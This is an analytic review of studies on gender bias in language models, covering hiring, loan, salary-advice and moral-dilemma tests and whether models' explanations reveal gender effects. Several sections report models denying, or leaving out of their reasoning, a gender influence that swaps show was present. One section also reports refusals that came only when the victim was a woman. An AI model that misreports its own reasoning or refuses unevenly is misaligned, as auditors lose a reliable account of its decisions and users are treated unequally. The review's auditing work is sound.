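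Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, compared models with people on a similar decision about immigration. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two would-be immigrants 10,000 times, using the design of an earlier experiment on people. The models slightly preferred women, much as people had. But GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had previously entered illegally, whereas a past illegal entry made people only 28.7% less likely to choose an applicant.

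*MASCA* (2025) found a larger effect in a small test of credit decisions. Switching the applicant from male to female changed 14 of 115 outcomes (12%). The system's accuracy fell from 65% to 58%, but we can't tell from this whether it approved more women or fewer. With so few applicants, several of the changes could also be ordinary variation between runs.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide \$10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in the names, the models usually split the money equally, much as models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study declared ties between identical applications. When the requests also told different stories, which made the test less obvious, the gaps between racial groups rose from \$36 to \$121. Those figures are for race, so they don't show how much a disguised test would change a gender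 gap. Havinga's test showed the models one person at a time, so no matching pair could reveal what was being tested.

### Why the top answer can exaggerate a preference

Software that uses a decision model often acts on the likeliest answer and ignores how close the alternatives were. This can turn a slight preference into a large disparity. In an invented example, a model hesitates between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6:

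| Victim | Probability of 2 | Probability of 6 | Average rating | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 55% | 45% | 3.8 | 2 |
| Man | 45% | 55% | 4.2 | 6 |
| Gap | | | 0.4 | 4 |

Havinga found the same thing in real models. When the stake was a nuclear apocalypse, Jev's ratings of harassing a man and harassing a woman differed by 1.69 points on average, but its top answers differed by 4.5 points.

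The effect also appeared when the models guessed who had written phrases with no gender cue, such as one on learning about volcanoes in class. The model clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy", but when its top answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time. A slight preference for "girl" on most phrases could produce this gap. For example, if the probability of "girl" were 62% for nine phrases in ten and 32% for the tenth, the average would be 59%, but "girl" would be the top answer for 90% of the phrases.

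A model's top answer can also hide a preference, because a shift in probability often leaves the most likely option unchanged. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit of peer review in which biases that seemed weak in models' ratings showed up in the probabilities behind those ratings.

Bolzoni and Capraro averaged their results over 50 runs. Each run is a draw from the model's probabilities, so these averages are closer to the probability measure, and comparing them with Havinga's top answers is misleading. Havinga recommends that auditors read the model's output the same way the software using it will.

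### What a confidence threshold does

Makers of decision models advise acting only on confident answers. If a question has $k$ options and the likeliest has probability $p_{\max}$, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{k\,p_{\max} - 1}{k - 1}$$

which is 0 when the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. A threshold of 0.5, the example Havinga used, requires a probability of 75% in a yes/no decision and 67% when there are three options.

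Havinga tested this threshold on questions that don't give enough information to answer them. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which one is the secretary or that it cannot tell. IBM's granite-switch named a person in 347 of 570 such questions, and 76% of those answers fitted a stereotype. The threshold kept 212 of those answers, and 85% of these fitted a stereotype. It removed roughly a third of the stereotyped answers and three-fifths of the other answers. The share of stereotyped answers also rose in two other models but fell slightly in d1.

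In the 70 decisions about people, the threshold worked better. Only one of the gender swaps that reversed the top answer had a confident answer on both sides. But this count leaves out pairs in which only one answer passes the threshold. If a man's loan application has a 74% probability of "yes", a shift of 0.10 in log-odds gives a woman with the same application almost 76%. Software with a 75% threshold would approve her loan automatically and send his application to a human reviewer.

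### Choosing between a woman and a man

In Rozado's experiments for the Manhattan Institute, published in January 2026, 20 models read documents about a woman and a man and picked one of the two people. Each pair appeared twice, with the genders swapped. In 12 scenarios where being picked was good, such as getting a mortgage or a university place, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. In 12 others where being picked was bad, such as eviction or deportation, they picked her 48.7% of the time.

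Women had a significant advantage in every favourable scenario except two medical ones, organ transplants and emergency treatment. Human protectiveness would instead predict the largest advantage for women where someone faces harm. Among the unfavourable scenarios, the only significant gap was in relationship disputes, where the models blamed the man more often.

The near-parity in unfavourable scenarios may hide some favouritism. Suppose the models have a tendency to name the woman whatever the question, worth $n$ percentage points, and a tendency to give her the better outcome, worth $f$. Then

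$$n + f = 6.4 \qquad n - f = -1.3$$

so $n$ is about 2.6 and $f$ about 3.9. On this reading, the models favour women in both kinds of scenario, but the tendency to name the woman offsets most of the effect when being picked is bad. The calculation assumes that both tendencies are equally strong in all the scenarios, which Rozado did not test.

Earlier models also showed the bias in relationship disputes. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 29 disagreements between spouses, such as whether to send their children to a private school, and asked who was right. Every model sided with women more often than with men, and people with gender-neutral names came in between. When the scores are converted into percentages, the models sided with the woman over the man between 55% (Llama 2 70B) and 82% (OpenAI's text-davinci-002)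 of the time, with GPT-4o at 60%.

In 16 of the disagreements, one spouse took a traditionally male position, for example by insisting that the other stay at home with the children. The models tended to side with the other spouse, whatever names the couple had. They may have been rejecting traditional gender roles or just favouring the person under pressure. Without people's verdicts on the same disagreements, it is unclear whether the models' preference for women copies a human one.

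### Human protectiveness or post-training?

A preference for women could come from human writing, which reflects the norm that women deserve protection, or from post-training that overcorrects for bias against women. The moral dilemma results fit the first explanation best. The models favour women, as people did in the human studies, and Havinga found the same gap in the models that three of the decision models were built from.

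These underlying models may have had post-training of their own, which weakens that finding. Only Qwen3.5-4B-Base has a name suggesting that it had none. Its gap for harassment averaged 0.59 points over the five stakes, compared with 1.09 in Kev, the decision model built on it. This suggests that the preference can exist before post-training and that later training can enlarge it. But Qwen3.5-4B-Base was unreliable. In the phrases task, it attributed 37% of the phrases explicitly about a boy to a girl.

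Levy and colleagues argue that safety training reduces the preference for women. Their main evidence is a series of three OpenAI models that sided with the woman 82%, 74% and 66% of the time. Only the last had documented safety training. But when the two older OpenAI models are excluded, models with documented safety training sided with the woman 62% of the time on average, and models without it 61%. So safety training doesn't seem to have created the preference. Another part of post-training could have, since the models without safety training had still been trained to follow instructions.

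Some of the moral dilemma results do point to post-training. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 refused only when the victim was a woman, and developers deliberately teach models to refuse requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to abusing a woman but not to torturing her, which also looks more like a learned reaction to a sensitive phrase than a general concern for women. Ordinary text could teach that reaction too, since much of what people write about abuse concerns women.

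Women's advantage in loans and university places is the hardest to explain. It resembles the preference for women in some hiring audits, which researchers have suggested may be overcorrection. It could also have a human source other than protectiveness, since Graso and colleagues cite research finding that people view women more positively than men. Havinga did not test the underlying models on the loan and visa decisions, so those results can't show at which stage of training the advantage arose.

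## Does a model's advice depend on the gender of the person asking?

Several models advise women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. The evidence for gender gaps in other kinds of advice is weaker. The size of the gap depends on the model, the question and how the user's gender is indicated.

Unlike a job applicant, a user who asks for advice makes the final decision, but rarely sees what the model would have told someone of another gender. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 31% of people who use these models at least weekly ask them for personal advice at least occasionally. If a model recommends lower salary requests or safer investments to women, it can pass on a human pattern to women who would not have followed it on their own.

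Human advisers also seem to treat women and men differently. *Implicit bias in LLMs* (Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav) cites an audit in Hong Kong in which financial advisers gave women worse advice than men, and a study of German banks whose advisers offered women and men different products. None of the experiments below put the same questions to human advisers, so they can't show whether the gap is larger for models than for humans.

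### Knowledge, ratings and salaries

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave models three tasks. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects after a prompt assigned it a persona, such as a woman, a man or a refugee. Only five of 720 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, fewer than the about 36 that chance could produce at the 5% level.

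The other two tasks varied the user's gender instead. In the second task, the user answered one of the same questions and asked whether the answer was correct. In every case with a significant gender gap, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's. This happened even when the answers were wrong, so women sometimes got worse feedback.

In the third task, the user asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. In some cases the models suggested substantially less to women than to men. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (28%) were statistically significant, but the 28% doesn't measure gender bias, because only 40 of the 400 compared women with men and the rest compared ethnic groups or types of migrant.

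The results differ between the tasks partly because of how each one measures bias. A slight preference can shift a suggested salary but will rarely change an answer the model is confident of.

Some press coverage of the study was misleading. Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* quotes a news story in which OpenAI's o3 advised a woman to request \$280,000 and a man \$400,000, but the study did not test o3.

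### Negotiating a job offer

The reports of October 2026 that AI gives women worse salary advice, such as WXYZ's *Interactive* (2026), were based on a larger study, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) first sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, each stating the candidate's gender. The recommended salaries were \$2,408 higher on average for men than for women.

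The researchers then sent 20,000 requests to each of four models, signalling gender only through first names and matching pronouns. All four recommended higher figures to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at \$15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at \$1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. Effect sizes ran from 0.14 to 0.56. If the recommendations follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 54% of the time at the smallest effect size and 65% at the largest.

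The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. Remote work and parental leave each had 2.3 times the odds of a higher ranking when the candidate was a woman rather than a man. Stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. The prompts contained nothing about children or preferences.

To see whether this followed a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 Americans how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly people linked a term to caregivers, the more the models favoured it for women, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This is good evidence that the models' priorities match a widely shared belief. But women may also value flexibility more than men on average, in which case the ranking would also match real preferences. Testing this would require data on how much women and men want each term.

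### Writing in a way associated with women

A user's writing style can also signal gender. For *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct. They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

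The woman-associated versions generally got simpler and less formal replies, though the results varied by model and type of document. In a follow-up with GPT-4, job applications differed by about 0.4 of a US school grade in reading level (13.3 against 13.7), and their length did not differ significantly.

The models may simply have mirrored the style of the request. In an interview for *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), Van Koevering said that mirroring accounted for a third or less of the effect. But that figure is the share of all the variation among replies that the complexity of the prompts could predict, not the share of the gap between the two versions. A gap of 0.4 standard deviations would account for only about 4% of all the variation, so mirroring could explain the whole gap while predicting far less than a third of the variation. A separate,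 more convincing test found that hedges and similar words carried over into the replies could explain part of the gap for only a few measures.

A bigger problem is that the rewriting made the woman-associated prompts less realistic. On a five-point scale of realism, human raters gave them 3.35, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real prompts. One rewrite began "I was just thinking, maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" a cover letter. Few real women write this way, and the models may have been reacting to the stilted wording.

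Van Koevering and Field also told GPT-4 to sign the document with a woman's or a man's name, which made no significant difference. A man who hedges would therefore get much the same reply as a woman who hedges. If women hedge more, they will get simpler replies on average, even without any stereotype about women.

It is also unclear whether the difference harms anyone, since a simpler email may be better. In a partial check, GPT-4 compared pairs of documents and judged which writer seemed more competent. It chose the writer of the direct-prompt document 25 times and the other writer 11 times. The remaining 67 usable comparisons were ties.

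### Nurses and web developers

Etgar and colleagues used occupation as the gender cue in an earlier experiment with GPT-4. Each of their six prompts described an imaginary 30-year-old user who wanted to invest \$150,000, and each gave the user a different occupation. The occupations formed three pairs, with the same income for both users in a pair: preschool teacher and construction worker, registered nurse and web developer, and nurse practitioner and engineering manager. The researchers ran each prompt 400 times, producing 2,400 conversations.

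GPT-4 suggested starting or investing in a business to 61% of users in male-typed occupations and 29% of those in female-typed occupations. For speculative investments such as cryptocurrency, the rates were 49% and 21%. It more often suggested paying off debt and consulting a financial adviser to users in female-typed occupations. The researchers also describe the advice to these users as more patronising, but the average patronising scores were 0.0111 and 0.0109, a difference of only about 2%.

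An occupation signals much besides gender. GPT-4 suggested speculative investments to 16% of users who earned \$41,000 and 44% of those who earned \$76,000, so if the incomes had differed, they could have explained part of the apparent gender gap. Even at equal incomes, a web developer may have skills that suit an online business, and a nurse may know more about healthcare companies.

Etgar and colleagues reran the nurse and web developer prompts and stated the user's gender, to separate its effect from that of occupation. The table shows the percentage-point gaps in how often GPT-4 made each suggestion.

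| Suggestion | Developer minus nurse, gender not stated | Developer minus nurse, gender stated | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | +34 | +17 | +14 |
| Speculative investments | +49 | +15 | +7 |
| Financial adviser | −22 | −6 | −10 |
| Paying off debt | −10 | −6 | −6 |
| Insurance and health | −26 | −15 | −2 (not significant) |

The gap between nurses and developers shrank but did not disappear when the prompt stated the gender, so occupation had an effect beyond implying gender. Etgar and colleagues attribute a significant part of the original gap to implied gender. But the gap in the last row also shrank by 11 points, even though stated gender had no significant effect on it. Something else about the longer prompt must have reduced that gap, and could have reduced the others too.

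The last column is the clearest evidence of a gender effect, because it compares women and men in the same occupations.

### What a chatbot remembers

Users rarely state their gender when they ask for advice, but a stored name, a profile or earlier conversations may reveal it to a chatbot. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested how much the type of cue matters. They gave seven models 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and signalled the user's gender, ethnicity or age in six ways. They looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait.

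| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| User states the trait in the message | 20 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt (background instructions to the model) | 1 of 24 |

These figures cover all three traits, and many of the gender differences were between nonbinary users and everyone else. The figures suggest that experiments that state the user's gender may exaggerate its effect in ordinary use. The result for conversations is less certain, because the researchers used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics.

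Names had little effect in this test but a clear effect in the study by Born and colleagues. That study paired names with pronouns, which make gender more obvious, and sent each model 20,000 requests, enough to detect much smaller gaps.

Eloundou and colleagues tested whether users' names stored in ChatGPT's memory affect its replies. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to random English prompts, and no significant difference in quality, such as accuracy. But gender has little relevance to most everyday requests, so this low average could hide larger gaps in particular kinds of advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% for requests to write a story. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* also acknowledges that information other than names probably affects how the chatbot treats users.

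Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that a model's memory of a user could make bias permanent across that user's conversations. They did not test this, because they stated the user's gender in the prompt. A saved profile that includes "the user is a woman" might have the same effect as stating it in the prompt, while stored conversations might have a weaker effect.

### Tailoring or stereotyping?

Advice that differs by gender is sometimes better. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness and nausea are symptoms of a heart attack for many women, but may not signal an emergency for most men. A model that ignored gender when advising on these symptoms could put women at risk.

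Salary advice is harder to judge, because the best request depends on how employers will react. MIT Sloan (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,133 HR professionals saw lower-class candidates as less cooperative than higher-class ones for making the same salary request, and rated them lower for hiring. Suppose that women face a similar penalty. A candidate can accept \$100,000 or ask for \$110,000, but the employer may respond by withdrawing the offer, which would leave the candidate with an \$80,000 job. If $q$ is the chance of withdrawal, asking is worth on average

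$$110{,}000\,(1-q) + 80{,}000\,q = 110{,}000 - 30{,}000\,q$$

This is more than \$100,000 only if $q$ is below one third. If employers withdrew 10% of offers to men who asked and 40% of offers to women who asked, asking would gain a man \$7,000 on average and cost a woman \$2,000. The lower request would then be in her interest, although a good adviser would explain the risk and let her decide. If the risk were smaller, such as a 20% chance of withdrawal, she should still ask.

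Guessing what someone wants is harder to defend, because the model could ask instead. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) includes an example in which a user's date had suggested splitting the bill. The user asked Grok-4 how to express "my preference" but didn't say what it was. Two of three answers to a man assumed that he would rather pay, while the answers to a woman assumed a more traditional preference, with phrases such as "makes me feel valued".

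Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. For investments, the average may not be accurate. Etgar and colleagues asked 296 Americans which of GPT-4's 12 types of suggestion they would consider, and women and men differed on only three. Women were more likely to consider paying off debt, which matches GPT-4's advice, but women and men did not differ significantly on businesses or speculative investments, where GPT-4's advice differed most by gender.

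To separate tailoring from stereotyping, an experimenter could supply the facts that gender might stand in for, by having women and men state the same family situation, attitude to risk and goals. A model that had used gender only to guess these things should now give both the same advice. If a gap remains, the experimenter could add that the employer never penalises bargaining. A model that had advised women to ask for less to protect them from a penalty should then advise them to ask for as much as men.

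The quality of advice needs a separate check, because advice that differs by gender may be equally good, while advice that looks the same may be worse for one gender. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that models helped users of every gender, age and nationality with career questions, in replies of similar length, but the tone varied. For salary advice, an experimenter could use measured employer reactions to calculate what each user would earn on average by following it. If women would earn more by following the advice given to men, the model is giving women worse advice.

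## Can a model tell us whether gender moved its decision?

Asking a model whether gender affected its decision is the easiest method, but the answer is weak evidence, because models often deny that gender influenced decisions that change when the genders are swapped. Researchers can also measure which words a model associates with women and men, or swap the genders and compare the decisions. These methods often give different results for the same model.

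### Word associations

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with tests of bias that GPT-4 passed. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each word.

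For school subjects, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{girl, arts})}{N(\text{girl, all})} + \frac{N(\text{boy, science})}{N(\text{boy, all})} - 1$$

where $N(\text{girl, arts})$ is the number of arts and humanities subjects that the model labels "girl", and $N(\text{girl, all})$ is the total number it labels "girl". A score of 0 means no association, 1 a complete stereotype and −1 a complete reversal. In one answer, GPT-4 labelled seven subjects "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven "boy", five of them sciences. That gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

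Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, four of them about gender or sexual orientation. On average, the models showed 19 of the 21. They tended to link women with home, the humanities and words that suggest a lack of power. The scores can't be compared with people's scores, because the human test measures how fast people respond. As in other forced-choice tests, even a weak association can produce a high score.

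### Choosing between two people

To see whether such associations carry over into decisions, Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. In one task, a married couple, Julia and Ben, must each lead a workshop, one on weddings and the other on management. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop, even though it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people.

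GPT-4 showed less bias when asked about one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. When it had to divide the two subjects between a woman and a man, it tended to assign science to the man.

The same preference can produce both results. Suppose a model's support for studying science is 8.2 out of 10 for a man and 8.0 for a woman, and it answers yes to anything above 5. It will approve both, so the yes/no question hides the difference. If only one of them can study science, it will pick the man every time. This choice reveals the preference but gives little information about its size.

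GPT-4 made more stereotyped decisions when its word associations were more stereotyped. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high with completely stereotyped associations as with no association, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. This figure covers all the stereotypes, not just those about gender. It may also be too high, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt and its word list could have influenced its decision. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to find any.

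### Answering a question and playing a character

Li and colleagues compared a model's direct answers with its actions. For the direct answers, they told the model that someone had evacuated after a flood warning and asked for the person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. For the actions, the model invented 100 characters of each gender, then decided as each one whether to evacuate. They did the same for race and political views, and for three other choices: whether to join a protest despite a safety warning, whether to share an article attacking a rival candidate, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

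Across the 12 combinations, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a given choice averaged 55 percentage points in GPT-4o's actions and 8 points in its direct answers. The gap was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations for actions, but in only one for direct answers. That combination accounts for nearly all of the 8-point average, because GPT-4o always guessed that the protester was liberal.

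This contrast is weaker evidence about gender than it looks. Only four of the 12 combinations involved gender, and one of those, the choice of career, had no significant gap. The direct question also allowed the model to answer "unknown", while the characters had to choose.

More importantly, the prompt for writing each character asked how likely that person would be to evacuate, so GPT-4o could write a stereotype into the description and then follow it. The gender gap in evacuation disappeared when the descriptions left out this detail or gave only a name and a gender. This resembles the earlier result that models exaggerated women's caution much more when labelling investors than when investing.

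The career result may have a simpler explanation. The published prompt for the career characters covers their social media habits, and the one for the article-sharing characters covers their career values. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers ran the prompts as published, the career characters lacked the kind of detail that produced the gap in evacuation.

### Swapping the genders in a conflict of values

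Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, built a larger test that changes only gender. In each scenario, two people propose decisions that favour different values, such as security and self-direction. The test has 3,600 of these conflicts, written in Chinese and set in families, workplaces, education and public life.

Each conflict has five versions: no stated genders, two men, two women, a man and a woman, and the same man and woman with their roles swapped. The researchers showed the two proposals in both orders, which makes 36,000 prompts for each of seven models. They compared every pair of versions, and the models changed their decision in 6.4% of comparisons on average.

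Liu and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, and the one model they tested repeatedly was almost perfectly consistent. Random variation between runs therefore probably explains few of the changes. But they don't report how often a harmless rewording changes a decision, so some of the 6.4% may come from the models' ordinary sensitivity to wording.

One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much. It turns two men into two women, which changes as many gender labels as swapping a man and a woman but doesn't give either proposal an advantage over the other for coming from a woman. It is not a true placebo, because the gender information still changes.

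| Model | Flip rate, two men become two women | Flip rate, man and woman swap roles | Flips after a swap that favour the woman | Woman's proposal chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.3% | 9.4% | 99% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% | 8.0% | 98% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.0% | 5.6% | 97% | 52.6% |
| GLM4-9B | 3.3% | 5.7% | 86% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 7.4% | 85% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.5% | 9.9% | 78% | 52.7% |
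| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% | 9.7% | 69% | 51.8% |

A flip after a swap means the model favoured the woman both times or the man both times. Prompt sensitivity alone should produce about equal numbers of each, so it can't explain why 99% of Qwen3-14B's flips favoured the woman. Many of Llama 3.1 8B's flips are probably noise. It flipped about as often as Qwen3-14B after a swap, but its flips were much less one-sided, and it flipped almost as often when two men became two women.

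### Why the overall share stays close to half

The woman's proposal won in up to 99% of the flips but in only 52% to 55% of all decisions. Both figures are correct. When a model doesn't flip, it supports the same proposal twice, once when it comes from the woman and once when it comes from the man. These pairs therefore always split evenly, and only the flips can tilt the total. If $f$ is the flip rate and $w$ is the share of flips that favour the woman, her overall share is

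$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) + fw = \tfrac{1}{2} + f\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For Qwen3-14B, the woman's share is 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.485, or 54.6%. Its flips consistently favour the woman, but they occur in few cases, so her share would have been only 54.7% even if every flip had favoured her.

In those cases, the model was probably already close to undecided. Across all the comparisons, models flipped slightly more often when the two values were closely related (6.6%) than when they were far apart (5.9%). The models' overall ranking of the values hardly changed with gender.

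Stating gender may exaggerate its effect, as with advice to users. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that most models had a smaller net bias in dilemmas that gave people's names than in those that stated their gender or race.

### What the models said about gender

In every prompt, Liu and colleagues also asked the model to label gender's influence on its decision as direct, indirect, none or undeterminable. When a swap changed the decision, they counted the pair as a denial if at least one of its two labels was "none". All of the changed pairs were denials for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max, at least 96% for the other two Qwen models, and 77% for GLM4-9B. Only 5% and 7% were denials for the two Llama models, because these models labelled about 90% of their decisions "indirect influence".

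This doesn't make the Llama models' accounts of their own decisions more reliable. Admitting an indirect influence is informative only if a model does so more often when gender mattered than when it didn't. The denial rate can't show whether this is the case, because it covers only the decisions that changed.

Asking about gender didn't create the gender effect, at least in Qwen3-Max. When the researchers asked this model for the decision alone, its average flip rate rose from 3.4% to 4.2%. Commenting on gender may have made the model slightly less likely to rely on it, or writing out reasons may have made its decisions more consistent.

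### Could the denials be true?

Whether gender influenced a model's decision depends on what it would have decided if the prompt had given a different gender. The model receives only one version of the prompt, and a single decision can't show what it would have done with another. If the model denies that gender influenced it, that denial is therefore closer to a prediction than to a report, and may be wrong even if the model isn't lying.

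Some of the denials may be right. Suppose a model supports proposal A when the prompt states no genders. It still supports A when the woman proposes A, but it switches to B when she proposes B. Compared with the version without genders, gender changed only the second decision, so the model would be correct to deny gender's influence after the first. With only two options, whenever swapping the genders changes the decision, one of the two decisions must match the one made without genders. By this standard, a model that denied gender's influence once and admitted it once could have been right both times, but Liu and colleagues would still count the pair as a denial.

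This can't justify GPT-4o-mini's answers, which denied any influence from gender in both versions of every pair where the decision changed. By the same standard, half of those denials must be wrong, except where prompt sensitivity rather than gender changed the decision.

A model might still be able to predict what it would have done. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an edit to a prompt would have changed their behaviour, then made the edit to check. Training models on the results made their predictions considerably more accurate. But a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has inside knowledge of its own decisions.

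*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour slightly better than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. Even if this advantage is real, it hardly matters for an audit of gender, because anyone who can put the question to the model can also swap the genders in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

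### When the explanation never mentions gender

Most users never ask about gender, so they have only the reasoning the model gives with its decision. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) sorts such reasoning by whether it relies on a biasing cue, mentions the cue but dismisses it, or leaves it out. Reasoning that leaves gender out can mislead a reader just as much as reasoning that denies its influence.

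In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for cues that changed models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. In hiring, gender was such a cue for five of the seven models. Every such gender effect favoured women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring. The hiring decisions were all for software engineering jobs, so the experiment can't show whether the preference depends on the occupation.

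Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A mention of gender therefore does not prove that it affected the decision.

An explanation that leaves out gender can also be accurate. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models that judged written answers and stories never mentioned gender labels in their explanations, and the labels had no systematic effect on their verdicts. The writer's age did affect the verdicts, but the explanations hardly ever mentioned it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that models consistently left people's identity out of their explanations, whether or not it had affected their answers.

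### What explanations are good for

A model's explanations still help predict its decisions. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Other models predicted the decision in the second case, with and without the model's explanation of its first decision. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote them. They were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average reduction was 6%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every model that used them.

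One of the misleading explanations concerned gender. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, so that continuing would kill the women, it swerved and killed the men. The principle therefore did not explain the first decision, but it gave an auditor a rule to test by swapping the genders.

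Auditors can also compare the explanations a model gives for women and for men. In Li and colleagues' flood scenario, 16 of the 100 female characters mentioned children or pets when explaining their decisions, compared with two of the 100 male characters. This difference doesn't prove that concern for children caused more of the women to evacuate, but auditors could test that by giving the women and men the same family.

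*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, not as a record of how the model decided. If a model rejects an applicant because she lacks management experience, a recruiter can check her CV and decide whether the job requires it. But the recruiter can't tell whether the model would have rejected a man with the same CV for the same reason. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, so an audit should request one only if the recruiter's software does.

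## How can a gender effect be traced to a stereotype?

A gender effect that exceeds both the noise floor and the effect of a placebo change could come from a stereotype, but it has at least four other possible causes. The table lists them for a model that makes more cautious choices when told it is a woman.

| Explanation | Why the model is more cautious as a woman | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
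| Belief | It has learned what people expect of women | Grade tasks by the strength of the stereotype |
| Real behaviour | It has learned how women choose | Use tasks where belief and behaviour disagree |
| Published findings | It has read that women are more cautious in this experiment | Use new tasks that are absent from the literature |
| Post-training | Its developers' later training changed how it treats gender | Test the same model before and after post-training |
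| Something else in the cue | The cue also suggests a different age, class or income | Use several kinds of cue |

Several of these can be true at once. Checking the cue first makes sense, because a gap that comes from class or income is weak evidence of a stereotype about women and risk.

### What else the cue carries

A name rarely signals only gender. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) explain that names can also indicate ethnicity, caste, religion or class, and that these associations vary with time and place. Andrea tends to be a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. People in Germany associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, so if an experiment compared Kevin with a woman whose name suggests wealth, researchers could mistake an effect of class for one of gender.

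Models detect these signals. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested what several models inferred from the names in an audit, and all of them agreed on the gender of 93% of the names. One model also classified 93% of the names associated with Black people as lower-status, while another classified none of them that way. The human figure was 56%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) separates the effects of gender and class. It measures the effect of gender with first names that don't signal class, such as Carla and Rodrigo, then combines each gender with low-status and high-status names, such as Nayareth and Agustina for women and Byron and Agustín for men.

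Stating the gender outright creates a different problem, because the model still fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) demonstrated this by having GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varying the prices of 40 grocery products. When a product's price was raised, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase of it and for competing products. Real shoppers bought less as the price rose, but the simulated ones bought most at middling prices.

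A model told that it is a woman may respond as if it also had a lower income, a different job or young children. Suppose it responds as if women earn \$15,000 less than men, and each \$10,000 of lost income raises its share of cautious choices by 2 percentage points. This income difference alone would produce a 3-point gap between women and men, even if the model had learned no stereotype about women and risk.

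An experimenter can check for this by asking the model to fill in the persona's income, job and family, then giving women and men the same details and seeing how much of the gender gap remains. But the model can give too much weight to a stated detail. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Adding personal details made the predictions more accurate at first, but adding still more made them less accurate.

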